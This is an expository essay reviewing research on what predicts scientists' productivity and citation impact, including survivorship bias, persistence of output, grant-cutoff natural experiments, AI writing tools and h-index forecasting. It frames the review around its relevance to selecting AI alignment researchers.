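# What predicts a researcher's productivity and impact, and how far it applies to AI alignment

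## What career studies measure and whom they leave out

The science of science is a field in which sociologists, economists, physicists and information scientists use records of papers, citations, grants and jobs to study how discoveries come about and how research careers unfold. Some of them follow individual researchers over decades and ask why a few publish so much more than the rest, which researchers produce work that others use, and how much of this was predictable at the start of their careers.

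Universities admit doctoral students, and funders and laboratories choose researchers, largely before the candidates have done the work that will show whether the choice was good. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, funders and employers have less evidence for these choices because the field is young and part of its work happens outside universities. Most of the published findings come from older sciences, and how far they apply to alignment depends on what the studies counted as success and which careers they followed.

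### Databases and employment records

Most career studies start from a bibliographic database, an index of papers that also records which earlier papers each one cites. Web of Science was the main one for decades. It grew out of the Science Citation Index, which Eugene Garfield developed to help librarians and researchers find relevant articles. *The effect of data sources on the measurement of open access* explains that the index covered only the most cited journals from the beginning, because nobody could index all 50,000 or so journals of the time by hand. Scopus and Google Scholar arrived in 2004, and OpenAlex, an open database, in 2022.

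Citation databases still differ a good deal in coverage. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies Between OpenAlex* (2025) cites a comparison in which 95% of Web of Science was in English, against 75% of OpenAlex. *Search where you will find most*, a comparison of 56 databases, found that Google Scholar was the most comprehensive in almost every subject. The choice of database can determine whether a researcher appears to have had any impact. In *The illusion of academic visibility*, a study of legal scholarship in a small state, 57.1% of the researchers at one institution had no citations in Web of Science. Median counts in Web of Science and Scopus were generally lower than in Google Scholar.

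Counting journal papers also leaves out the main results of computer scientists, who publish them at conferences. In 2017 *US News and World Report* ranked the world's computer science departments by their journal papers in Web of Science, and the Computing Research Association called the result "nonsense", as Dashun Wang and Albert-László Barabási recount in *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of their book *The Science of Science*.

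Even with a good database, researchers who study careers have to work out which papers belong to which person. People share names, change them, or publish under several spellings, and many records lack first names. Prolific authors are easier to identify than occasional ones. Wang and Barabási give this as one reason many studies concentrate on unusually long careers.

Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, used employment records from a census of 295,089 tenured and tenure-track professors at 368 US universities from 2011 to 2020. The records included each person's doctoral university, year of doctorate and rank. Such records show where professors trained and whether they stayed, but they leave out anyone who never got a post of this kind, including most postdoctoral researchers and the staff of company laboratories.

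### Output, impact and the division of credit

Output, or productivity, is how much a researcher publishes in a given time. *Productivity of a Scientist* reports that the typical scientist was an author on about 2.5 papers a year as of 2015. Raw counts are a poor way to compare researchers across fields, though. Over five years, the average member of a US history department produced 1.2 publications and the average chemist produced 10.5. A raw count also ranks a technician named on hundreds of papers above the people who had the ideas.

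Impact is how much other people use a work, and studies usually measure it by counting citations. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so some studies count only those from a fixed period after publication, such as the first ten years. A study that does this has to leave out papers less than ten years old. Citations are also only a proxy for use, because researchers sometimes cite a paper to criticise it or because of who wrote it.

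The h-index combines output and impact into one number, the largest h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose five papers have 50, 12, 6, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. It would still be 4 if the top paper had 5,000 citations, so the h-index is poor at identifying researchers with one great result. Prize committees look for such people, but so few researchers win a major prize that prizes cannot be used to compare the rest.

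All these measures need a rule for sharing credit among coauthors. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe write a paper that collects 30 citations. Under full counting, each of them gets one paper and 30 citations, so the paper adds three papers and 90 citations to the totals. Fractional counting, which Nielsen and Andersen report alongside full counting in their work on citation inequality, divides the credit equally, so each author gets a third of a paper and ten citations. If Ana writes six such three-author papers while Dev writes two alone, Ana is three times as productive as Dev under full counting and equally productive under fractional counting, but neither rule measures how much each author contributed.

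The rule for counting coauthored papers also affects measures of whole populations. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, the total number of papers divided by the number of scientists has fallen over the past century, while the average number of papers carrying a scientist's name has recently risen. The trends differ because scientists now coauthor more papers.

### Heavy tails and the top 1%

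In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few people account for a large share of the total. In *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) counted about 15.2 million authors in Scopus between 1996 and 2011. Of these, 150,608 (under 1%) published something every year. Among the rest, the median author had one item and three citations over the sixteen years, while an author at the 99th percentile had 53 items and 984 citations.

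At least one member of the every-year group was an author on 41.7% of all papers. Wang and Barabási describe this as the share that the group "puts out", which overstates its contribution because the figure gives the group full credit for papers written with outsiders. Ioannidis and colleagues report averages of 122.7 items per member and 4.9 for everybody else, which imply that the group, 1% of the people, held about a fifth of all authorships.

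William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, suggested why output might be so uneven. To publish a paper, a scientist has to clear a series of hurdles, such as finding a good problem, making progress on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, writing it up adequately and satisfying the referees. If output is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each hurdle, small advantages multiply. Someone twice as likely as a colleague to clear three of the hurdles, and equally likely to clear the others, will publish eight times as much. Multiplying many independent factors yields a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the paper count follows a bell curve, and Shockley found roughly that shape in the publication records of national laboratories. The factors cannot be identified from the shape alone, because money and luck would multiply in the same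 way as skill.

In a log-normal distribution, the share contributed by the top 1% depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. That share is Φ(σ − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A σ of 0.1 gives the top 1% about 1.3% of the total, hardly more than an equal share, and a σ of 1 gives them about 9%. A commenter on the forum version of *How much does performance differ between people* found much the same by simulation, and argued that people should stop treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property.

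The post *How much does performance differ between people* (Daniel and Todd, 2021) is a literature review, written mainly for junior researchers who want to study the question further and secondarily for decision-makers in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. For science, it relies on the Q model, in which a paper's citations equal luck multiplied by a constant specific to its author. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues fitted that model to the careers of physicists in 2016. Daniel and Todd calculate that the top 1% of these physicists write 4.0% of the papers and receive about 7.2% of the citations. Both figures come from fitted curves, not counts of real papers, and Daniel and Todd obtained the second by simulating samples of a million scientists.

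They report that the top 1% of workers in ordinary jobs, such as cooks, produce 3.7% of the total output, and conclude that heavy-tailed and thin-tailed distributions can look much alike in practice. This comparison seems to rest on a mistake, because they also put the standard deviation of output in such jobs at 0.318 of the mean, and a normal distribution with that spread gives the top 1% about 1.8% of the total, half of what they state. The gap between cooks and physicists in the top 1%'s share is therefore larger than their table suggests.

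The physicists were also a select group. Sinatra and colleagues kept only those with careers of at least 20 years, at least ten papers, and at least one paper in every five years, which left 2,887. The shares are quite different in other populations. Aarhus University's *21 per cent of all citations go to the elite* summarises Nielsen and Andersen's results for about four million authors, and Daniel and Todd list estimates for people who published in *Nature*.

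| Population | Quantity | Share of the top 1% | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists with long careers | Papers | 4.0% | Daniel and Todd |
| Physicists with long careers | Citations | 7.2% | Daniel and Todd |
| Scientists with at least the equivalent of one sole-authored *Nature* paper, 1958–2008 | Papers in *Nature*, fractional counting | 14% | Daniel and Todd |
| About four million authors, in 2000 | Citations | 14% | Aarhus University |
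| About four million authors, in 2015 | Citations | 21% | Aarhus University |

Daniel and Todd suspect that tails get heavier as a population becomes more selected, and the *Nature* row is consistent with this. But including occasional authors can have the same effect. Adding a hundred one-paper authors expands the top 1% by one person but adds few papers to the total.

None of these shares measures differences in ability. Aarhus University says the data do not show why citations have become more concentrated. One possible cause is cumulative advantage, in which early success brings grants and attention that make later success more likely. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* suggested another, that researchers tend to cite the same paper even when the next best is nearly as good.

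### Survivor samples

Most people who start publishing research stop within twenty years. *Quantifying attrition in science* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) followed 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000. About a third stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten. After 19 years, 29.4% of the women and 33.6% of the men were still publishing (Kwiek and Szymula, 2026, *Survivors in science*). A study that includes only people with twenty years of papers therefore leaves out most of those who started.

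A hypothetical example shows how studying only people who stay in research can mislead. Of 200 new researchers, 100 choose long, risky projects and 100 choose short, safe ones. Twenty of the risk-takers last ten years in research and publish 30 papers each, while 60 of the cautious group last ten years and publish 15 each. The others leave without publishing anything. Among those who stay, the risk-takers publish twice as much, but across everyone who started, they average 6 papers and the cautious group averages 9. A young researcher who looked only at the survivors would wrongly conclude that starting with risky projects leads to more papers on average.

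Leaving out people who quit research can also make a predictor look weaker than it is. If a strong first paper helps mainly by keeping people in research, a sample of those who stayed will show little or no benefit from it.

A similar pattern appears in real data. Research on broad populations has often found that women are cited less than men. Among the 41,424 long-term survivors in Kwiek and Szymula's later study, men and women had similar citation impact, though the men still published 23% more. Kwiek and Szymula rightly do not extend these findings to scientists in general.

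*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examines whether machine learning researchers who kept to their earlier lines of work lost impact after deep learning transformed the field. It samples authors at two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, and the yearly number of observations fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. If keeping to earlier work drove some people out of these conferences, comparing only those who stayed would miss part of its effect. The study therefore models who left and calculates bounds on its estimate.

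In *Historical comparison of gender inequality in scientific careers across countries and disciplines*, Huang, Gates and colleagues (2020) reconstructed the complete publication histories of over 1.5 million authors whose careers had already ended, so that short careers were counted as well as long ones. But whether a career has ended depends on the definition. Kwiek and Szymula define leaving science as ceasing to publish, so a chemist who moves to a company and invents things there without publishing counts as having left.

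### Correlation, forecast and cause

"Early citations predict success" can mean that early citations and success are correlated in some set of careers, that a rule based on early citations identifies which newcomers will succeed, or that the citations themselves cause success. Writers on research careers often switch between these meanings, though each needs different evidence.

Studies often describe associations using a few common statistics. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. Explained variance is the share of the differences in outcome that a measure accounts for. With a single measure, it is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25%. An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. If half of one group and a fifth of the other get a permanent post, the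 odds are 1 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 4, although the first group's chance of getting a post is only two and a half times as high.

Forecasting requires more than an association, because an analyst who tries many measures on one set of careers will find some that fit by luck. The proper test is to fix the rule first and then apply it to different people, using only the information available about them when the forecast is made.

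Causes are even harder to establish. Astronomers with more telescope time may do better because the time helps them, or because committees give more of it to better astronomers. Clouds provide a natural experiment that helps separate these explanations, because they spoil nights regardless of who booked them. If astronomers who happened to get clear skies go on to have better careers, the telescope time probably contributed.

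A selection committee can use a good predictor of success without knowing why it works, but someone designing a training programme needs to know what causes success. If famous laboratories produce successful researchers only because strong students choose them, sending other students there may achieve nothing. A committee that selects on paper counts also gives candidates a reason to split their results into the smallest publishable pieces, and paper counts may then no longer predict success as well.

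Performance can be heavy-tailed without being predictable. Daniel and Todd distinguish the differences in performance seen afterwards from those that could have been predicted. If luck alone decided who received citations, the top ten researchers in a thousand might still end up with 7% of them, but any ten people a funder picked in advance could expect only 1%. The case for being highly selective at the start of a career depends on the predictable differences.

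## Whether productive young scientists stay productive

The simplest forecast about researchers is that those who have published a lot will keep publishing a lot. Kwiek and Szymula (2025), in *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*, tested this on 320,564 scientists in 38 countries who had all been publishing for at least 25 years and were still active in 2023. They divided each career into an early stage (years 5 to 14 of publishing), a middle stage (years 15 to 24) and a late stage, for which they used output from 2019 to 2023. At each stage, they ranked the scientists within their discipline and split the ranking into tenths.

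Of the scientists in the top tenth for output early in their careers, 52.39% were still there at mid-career. Only 0.51% of the bottom tenth (162 people) rose to the top tenth, and 0.26% of the top tenth (82 people) fell to the bottom tenth. If early and later output were unrelated, all three percentages would be 10%. Fewer scientists stayed in the bottom tenth (37.41%) than in the top. The pattern was similar between mid-career and late career, with 53.83% of the top tenth staying there.

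Each tenth contains the same number of people, so the share of the mid-career top tenth that came from a given early tenth is also the chance that someone in that early tenth reached it. The table groups some of the lower tenths and gives average chances for them.

| Early-career position | Share of the mid-career top tenth that started there | Chance of reaching the mid-career top tenth | Same chance in computer science |
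|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 52.4% | 52.4% | 48.2% |
| Second tenth | 20.9% | 20.9% | 19.6% |
| Third tenth | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.7% |
| Fourth to seventh tenths | 14.1% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Bottom three tenths | 2.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Scientists in the top 10% early in their careers had a 52% chance of being in the top 10% at mid-career, compared with about 5% for everyone else. But a funder who backed only the early top 10% would have missed 48% of the mid-career top 10%, because nine times as many people started outside the early group. Backing the early top 30% would have included 84% of the later top performers, but only 28% of the people backed would have reached the top 10%.

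In computer science, the discipline closest to AI research, 48.24% of early-career top performers were still at the top at mid-career. This was the lowest share of any discipline studied, compared with about 57% in physics and 58% in mathematics. Kwiek and Szymula also fitted a statistical model that took account of gender, citations, team size and international collaboration. In computer science, the odds ratio for early top performers being in the top tenth at mid-career was 14.64. Their chance of getting there was 48%, roughly eight times the 6% chance for other researchers.

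The raw counts for computer science give an odds ratio of about 15.3 without any control variables, so the controls account for very little of the association. Early membership of the top tenth is a strong predictor compared with the others in the model, but the model's R², roughly the share of variance explained, was 0.18, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

A longer record is probably better evidence than a single good period. Kwiek and Szymula cite work by Abramo and colleagues that followed 2,883 Italian top performers over three consecutive four-year periods. Of these, 55% stayed at the top for two periods and 35% for all three, which implies that about 64% of those who stayed once did so again.

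### Limits of the persistence figures

The 52% applies only to people who published for at least 25 years, and nobody can know who they will be when choosing among researchers ten years into their careers. If a fifth of the early top performers later stopped publishing, an early top performer's chance of being a top performer at mid-career would be about 42%. The bottom tenth in this sample is also unusual because its members outlasted most of the people who started alongside them, so the 0.51% is not a struggling newcomer's chance of rising to the top.

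Some of the persistence may come from when scientists started publishing. Kwiek and Szymula ranked scientists within their discipline and career stage, but they do not appear to have separated those who started in 1973 from those who started in 1998. Publication rates rose between those years, so later starters would tend to rank higher at both career stages.

They weighted each paper by the rank of its journal, so one paper in a journal at the 80th percentile counted as much as two at the 40th. They also used full counting, so a professor who runs a large group gets full credit for every paper the group publishes with the professor's name on it. Lasting differences in productivity may therefore partly reflect the size of the group.

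A later article, Kwiek's (2026) *Nonlinear Journal Prestige Normalized Productivity (JPNP)*, describes an index that divides credit among coauthors and raises the journal's percentile, written as a fraction, to the power 2.5. One paper in a journal at the 80th percentile counts as much as 5.7 papers in journals at the 40th. Kwiek writes that the 38-country study used this index to sort scientists into tenths, but the study itself describes full counting. The choice of counting method could move many people between tenths, especially those who publish in large teams.

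An index like this also affects findings about top performers. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) reports that the most productive tenth of Polish scientists differ from the rest almost exclusively in how much they publish in the highest-ranked journals. But the paper selects that tenth using a measure that weights articles in such journals heavily, so the result follows partly from how it defines productivity.

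The paper on the 38 countries is also unclear about its control variables. The methods section describes citations, team size and international collaboration as whole-career values, but the results table labels them as early-career values. If they cover the whole career, the model uses information nobody would have when making a forecast, and its R² overstates how accurate that forecast could be.

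Kwiek has warned against using the results to judge individuals. In Times Higher Education's *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'* (2026), he said publication indicators work well for huge numbers of observations but "much worse at the individual level", and that there was "no reason to give up research early". He also pointed out that almost half of top performers come from lower tenths. The article misstates the main result by describing the top tenth as the top half.

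### Ranks last longer than yearly trends

A scientist can keep the same rank for decades while publishing more in some years than in others. Researchers long believed that a scientist's output rises quickly to an early peak and then declines slowly, but their evidence came mostly from averages over many people. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether individual careers look like the average.

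They matched publication records to the job histories of 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada. On average, output peaked about five years after a professor was hired, fell slowly for another five years and then stayed roughly level. For the 1,091 professors with careers of 10 to 25 years, they then fitted two straight lines joined at a change point:

- f(t) = b + m₁t, up to year t*
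- f(t) = b + m₁t* + m₂(t − t*), after year t*

Here f(t) is the number of papers in year t after hiring, b is output at the start, and m₁ and m₂ are the yearly changes in output before and after the change point t*. A career matches the standard story if output first rises (m₁ > 0) and then falls more slowly than it rose (m₂ < 0), with the change point within ten years of hiring. Only 20.1% of the professors met these conditions.

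Some of the other four-fifths may have followed the same pattern without it showing in the data. For two-thirds of the professors, two lines did not fit the data enough better than one to justify the extra parameters. But paper counts jump around from year to year, and a real bend is easy to miss with only 10 to 25 yearly counts per professor. A simpler check that needs no model still suggests that careers vary a great deal. The fifth year was the most common peak, but only 41.9% of professors had their best year within the first six, and some had it in their most recent year. Professors who left before 2011 are missing from the data, so careers that declined early and ended are probably underrepresented.

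Sunahara, Perc and Ribeiro (2023), in *Universal productivity patterns in research careers*, found more careers with a single peak, using a looser definition. They grouped 8,493 Brazilian researchers in 56 disciplines by how their output changed over their careers, after adjusting for the general rise in publishing and smoothing out yearly fluctuations. About 39% had a single peak and 35% had rising output. Most of the peaks came around mid-career or later.

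Many of the researchers whose output was still rising may not have reached their peak yet. Output had a single peak for 27% of researchers with 10 to 14 years of experience and 65% of those with more than 24, while it was rising for 45% of the first group and 19% of the second. Everyone in the sample held a national fellowship for productive researchers, so it would include few people whose output collapsed early.

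These findings are compatible with researchers keeping their rank. A professor whose output falls from nine papers a year to six may stay in the top tenth. An early record is therefore a better guide to how someone will compare with their peers over the next decade than to whether their output will rise or fall.

### Stable differences and cumulative advantage

One explanation for persistence is that scientists differ from the start in ability and motivation, an idea sociologists call the "sacred spark". The other is cumulative advantage, in which each success helps bring about the next. Either process could turn small differences in early records into lasting differences in output. Funders should try to find the right people if the differences between scientists are stable, but if advantages accumulate, funders partly create the success they later observe.

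Paper counts alone may not be enough to distinguish the two. Suppose each scientist has a fixed publishing rate, and these rates follow a gamma distribution across scientists (a common bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with parameters a and b. For someone who has published n papers in t years, the best forecast for the next year is (a + n)/(b + t) papers.

Suppose instead that all scientists start out identical, but each paper brings resources that raise its author's publishing rate, so that after n papers in t years the actual rate is (a + n)/(b + t). Both processes generate every possible publication record with exactly the same probability, a known result in probability theory, so they can't be distinguished from paper counts, however large the database. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, someone with 20 papers after five years can expect about 3.7 papers in the next year, and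 someone with five papers can expect about 1.2. The forecast is the same whether the first person is more able or was just lucky early on.

*Productivity Differences Among Scientists* (1974), by Paul Allison and John Stewart, argued that cumulative advantage should make output more unequal as a group of scientists grows older. According to Kwiek and Roszka, Allison and Stewart found that cumulative advantage explains part of the inequality. They compared scientists of different ages, and a later study by Allison and others followed the same groups over time. But widening inequality is not conclusive evidence of cumulative advantage, since output would also become more unequal if some people lost interest in research or took on more teaching. Cumulative advantage also cannot explain why the youngest scientists already differ, because they have had little time to accumulate any advantage.

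### Applicants just above and below the funding line

Grant competitions are a natural experiment on whether early success causes later success. Reviewers cannot score proposals precisely, so applicants just above the funding line should be very similar to those just below it. If their careers then diverge, the grant is the likely cause.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, used this method on a Dutch programme that offers €250,000 to recent PhDs and larger grants to mid-career researchers. The Matthew effect means cumulative advantage. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each early-career competition with the two highest-ranked losers. Of these narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years the winners had collected about €180,000 more from major Dutch and European grants,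 not counting the first grant. They were also more likely to have become full professors (28%, compared with 19% of the losers).

Part of the gap arose because the losers were less likely to apply for the mid-career grant: 40% of them did, compared with 59% of the winners. The figures imply that about 25% of the losers who applied succeeded, and 44% of the winners who did. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, which would close a little under a third of the gap. The rest might have arisen because the first grant impressed reviewers, or because its money made better proposals possible.

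Bol and colleagues found that early grants led to more money and better jobs, but applicants just above the funding line did not have noticeably more papers, more citations or a higher h-index than those just below it. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar result for medical researchers in the United Kingdom. Early grants raised their later research income but made no other difference to academic output in the sample as a whole, although women who won grants did gain citations.

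In these programmes, cumulative advantage strongly affected funding but can explain only a little of the persistence in output. The results cover only the effect of a single grant on applicants near the funding cutoff, so advantages that last for many years, such as a post at a prestigious university, could have larger effects.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), worth $1.3 million on average, with 623 who narrowly missed one. Before the decision, the groups were alike on all eleven characteristics the study measured, including papers, citations and the reputation of their institutions.

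Among those who continued to seek or receive NIH grants, narrow losers and narrow winners published about the same number of papers over the next ten years. But the narrow losers had more impact. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Wang and colleagues also estimate that a near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by 12.6 percentage points.

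If the weaker losers left, the rest would look better on average even if rejection improved nobody. A rough calculation suggests that such departures don't fully explain the gap. In the year after the decision, the share of losers still active was 11.2 percentage points lower than the share of winners. Suppose all the winners stayed, everyone wrote the same number of papers, and the losers who left would never have written a highly cited one. Their departure would then raise the losers' rate of highly cited papers from 13.3% to 15.0%, still short of the actual 16.1%. If many winners also left, departures could explain more of the gap.

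Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on the actual records. They removed winners who had few highly cited papers but many others, until the same share of each group remained. The losers still did better, with an odds ratio of 1.17, but the difference in the number of highly cited papers per person was no longer statistically significant.

The test assumes that anyone who stayed after losing would also have stayed after winning. This may be false. Staying meant continuing to apply for or receive NIH grants, and a strong researcher who has just lost has more reason to apply again soon than one who has just won. Suppose that half of each group are strong researchers, with 20% of their papers highly cited, and half are weaker ones, with 10%. After a win, 60% of both types stay, and their combined rate is 15%. After a loss, 90% of the strong researchers and 10% of the weaker ones stay, and their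 combined rate is 19%. Removing weaker winners until the groups are the same size raises the winners' rate only to 16%, so the losers still appear to have benefited from rejection, even though nobody's work changed.

Much of the apparent benefit of failure probably comes from who leaves and who reapplies. In data from six funders in Canada and Europe, applicants who narrowly missed funding and applied again had better-cited work between applications than narrow winners who applied again. But among all applicants near the funding cutoff, including those who never reapplied, winners and losers had similar citations afterwards.

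Whether or not rejection helps researchers, someone who narrowly missed a grant and is still doing research some years later may be at least as good a choice as someone who narrowly won. A committee would be wrong to treat the lost grant as evidence of lower ability.

### AI tools and paper counts

The scientists in the 38-country study had all published their first papers by 1998, so they built their early records long before language models could help with writing. A paper now takes less work, so the same number of papers may be weaker evidence of what a researcher can do.

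Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*), used the wording of abstracts to estimate when researchers began writing with language models. After they began, researchers posted about a third more papers on the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over half more on the servers for biology and social science. The increase was largest among researchers who were probably not native English speakers. Some of it may reflect timing, because researchers with several papers to finish have more reason to start using a language model.

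*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers AI in research more broadly, including machine learning methods for analysing data. Across 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. These figures don't isolate the effect of the tools, because scientists in large, well-funded groups may be both more productive and more likely to use AI.

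Even an increase of a third would change many people's ranks. On Kwiek and Szymula's measure, a late-career computer scientist needed a score of 3.59 to be in the top tenth and 2.39 to be in the second tenth. Someone with a score of 2.7 who published a third more would move into the top tenth if nobody else changed, but the ranks would stay the same if everyone's output rose by a third. Paper counts are therefore hardest to interpret while some researchers use these tools heavily and others do not.

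Language models could also make some comparisons between researchers fairer. Writing up results is one of the hurdles in Shockley's account of productivity, and it is higher for people who have to write in a second language. If language models lower it for them, their paper counts will depend less on their English and more on their research. But the models also make it easier to publish weak results, and a paper count does not distinguish those from strong ones.

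Weighting papers by journal reduces the reward for publishing many weak ones, but it relies on editors and referees to recognise good work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that one cue they can use, the complexity of the prose, has become unreliable. More complex prose went with a higher chance of journal publication in manuscripts written without a language model, but with a lower chance in those written with one.

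## How well early citations predict the impact of later work

Researchers who publish a lot tend to keep doing so, but a hiring committee usually cares more about whether other people will use a candidate's future work. Citations to the candidate's existing papers are an obvious guide. In *Does the h-index have predictive power?*, Hirsch (2007) compared the h-index, which he had invented, with total citations, citations per paper and number of papers. He concluded that the h-index best predicted future achievement.

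In 2012, Acuna, Allesina and Kording published a formula in *Nature* for predicting a scientist's future h-index. It is a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The five inputs are:

- the scientist's current h-index
- the square root of the number of papers they have written
- the number of years since their first paper
- the number of different journals they have published in
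- the number of papers they have in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*

The main sample was 3,085 neuroscientists who had an h-index of at least 5 and had published their first paper 5 to 12 years earlier, so the formula was not meant for people just starting out. *Predicting h-index*, a blog post about the article, reports that the formula explained 92% of the variance in the h-index one year ahead, 67% five years ahead and 48% ten years ahead. The team put a calculator online, and Northwestern University's *Predicting the Future Success of Scientists* (2012) presented the formula as an aid to hiring that was more than twice as accurate as the h-index alone.

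### Why the h-index is easy to forecast

Penner, Pan and colleagues applied the same kind of model to 762 careers in physics, biology and mathematics in *On the Predictability of Future Impact in Science* (2013). They argued that such figures greatly exaggerate how much anyone can predict, because the h-index can never fall, so a scientist's future h-index always includes the present one.

Suppose four researchers have h-indices of 4, 8, 12 and 16. Over the next five years they gain 3, 5, 5 and 3 points, reaching 7, 13, 17 and 19. The present h-index explains 95% of the variance in the future one. But it explains none of the variance in the gains, so it would not help a committee predict who would progress most. The two researchers who started lowest gained 8 points in total, the same as the two who started highest.

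Penner and colleagues worked out how large this effect would be if all scientists had the same prospects. They treated each year's rise in h as a random draw, independent of earlier years and from the same distribution for everyone. The correlation between a scientist's h-index t years into a career and the h-index Δt years later is then √(t/(t + Δt)), so the earlier h-index explains t/(t + Δt) of the variance in the later one. For scientists ten years into their careers, that is 91% one year ahead, 67% five years ahead and 50% ten years ahead.

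These figures almost exactly match those for the neuroscientists. A formula could reach this accuracy even if neuroscientists did not differ in lasting ways, though they may well differ.

Penner and colleagues also tested the point on artificial careers. In one test, they built careers by drawing each year's rise in h at random from the rises in the real data. A model that used only the current h-index explained more of the variance in these careers than the full model did in real ones. In a second test, they kept the number of papers each physicist wrote each year but replaced the papers with random ones from other physicists at the same career stage. The explained variance was again high. The second test is weaker evidence against the formula because it preserved real differences in output, which do persist.

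Mixing scientists of different ages adds to the problem. A professor has a higher h-index than a new PhD today and probably still will in ten years, so a model can score well just by separating older scientists from younger ones. Among prominent physicists and biologists, the model explained about 75% of the variance 15 years ahead when all career ages were combined, but less when Penner and colleagues analysed each career age separately.

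The same was true of 100 assistant professors from the top 50 physics departments in the United States, a sample closer to real hiring decisions. *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (2013) reports that the formula forecast the h-index respectably up to six years ahead when it combined all career ages, but was generally poor when it used only the first one, two or three years of a career.

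A high R² is therefore weak evidence that one model forecasts better than another. *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?* (2016) reports an R² of 0.92 for the h-index five years ahead, compared with 0.67 for the neuroscientists, but a wider range of career lengths in the sample could produce that gap even if the model were no better.

But the automatic correlation doesn't account for everything. Three years into a career, the random-draw model would explain only 23% of the variance ten years ahead, whereas Penner and colleagues found up to 63% among prominent scientists at that stage. Some of the rise in h must have been predictable, either because these scientists differed in lasting ways or because their early papers kept collecting citations.

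### Predicting the change in h

When Penner and colleagues predicted the rise in a scientist's h-index instead of its future value, the explained variance fell sharply. Among prominent scientists, the rise was most predictable for biologists, perhaps because many of them run large laboratories. It was much less predictable in the three samples of younger scientists: physics assistant professors, biologists and graphene researchers.

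The current h-index was also no longer the dominant input. The number of papers, the number of journals and the number of papers in top journals mattered more, and their weights varied between fields and career stages. A formula fitted to mid-career neuroscientists therefore can't simply be reused for young physicists.

*Predicting h-index* includes a small example of how a forecast can be more accurate for a total than for a rise. Its author had an h-index of 12 and used the formula to predict what it would be two years later. The prediction was 19 and the actual figure was 17, so the forecast was 12% too high for the total but 40% too high for the rise (seven points instead of five).

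Acuna accepted the criticism but replied that the formula still predicted better than the current h-index, which committees were already using. This is a fair reason to prefer the formula to the h-index, but a much simpler method may do equally well. According to Nature's *Divinations of academic success may be flawed* (2013), the psychologist Miguel García-Pérez matched the formula's accuracy by assuming that researchers would keep publishing and being cited at their recent rate.

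*Future publication success in science is better predicted by traditional measures* (2012) also favours recent rates over career totals as predictors. Past productivity and the average citation rate of past papers together explained about 60% of the variance in later publication success, while the growth rate of the h-index explained 37% to 52%. Some of that accuracy may arise because productive researchers tend to stay productive, and people who write more papers have more chances to collect citations.

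### Citations to old papers and to new ones

Even a rise in the h-index can come entirely from old work. A researcher whose ten papers have 12, 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 citations has an h-index of 6. If each paper gets five more citations, the h-index rises to 9, so a university that had just hired this researcher would see their record improve without getting any new research.

In *Predicting Scholars' Scientific Impact*, Mazloumian (2012) forecast future citations to scientists' existing papers separately from citations to papers they had yet to publish. He followed about 150,000 scientists and made both forecasts at a series of dates in each career, using ten indicators, including the h-index, total citations and citations per paper.

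Mazloumian tested how well ten indicators predict a scientist's future citations. Citations to existing papers were highly predictable, with 80% of the variance explained one year ahead, though accuracy fell over ten years. The best single indicator was the scientist's current number of citations per year, and adding the other nine helped only a little. Citations to new papers were hardly predictable at any point from one to ten years ahead, even with all ten indicators. Mazloumian concluded that committees should not give citation indicators much weight when they judge academic potential.

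His results may make new work look somewhat less predictable than it is. The shortest forecast counted a new paper's citations only in the year it was published, when most papers receive few. His statistical model also gave each scientist a separate baseline, which can absorb the lasting differences between scientists that a committee wants to detect, leaving less for the indicators to explain.

Penner and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a smaller group. They divided the first 15 years of each career into three five-year periods. For each period, they counted only the papers published in it and the citations those papers received before it ended, so that no paper or citation counted toward both the predictor and the outcome. Among prominent physicists, the correlation between one period and the next was low but statistically significant, and slightly weaker from the first period to the second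 than from the second to the third. The correlation was much smaller among the younger scientists.

They treat the results for prominent scientists as an upper limit on what anyone could predict for scientists in general, but early citations might predict more in a group that included future failures as well as future stars. Leaving out everyone who did badly reduces the differences within the sample, which usually weakens a correlation (an effect called range restriction).

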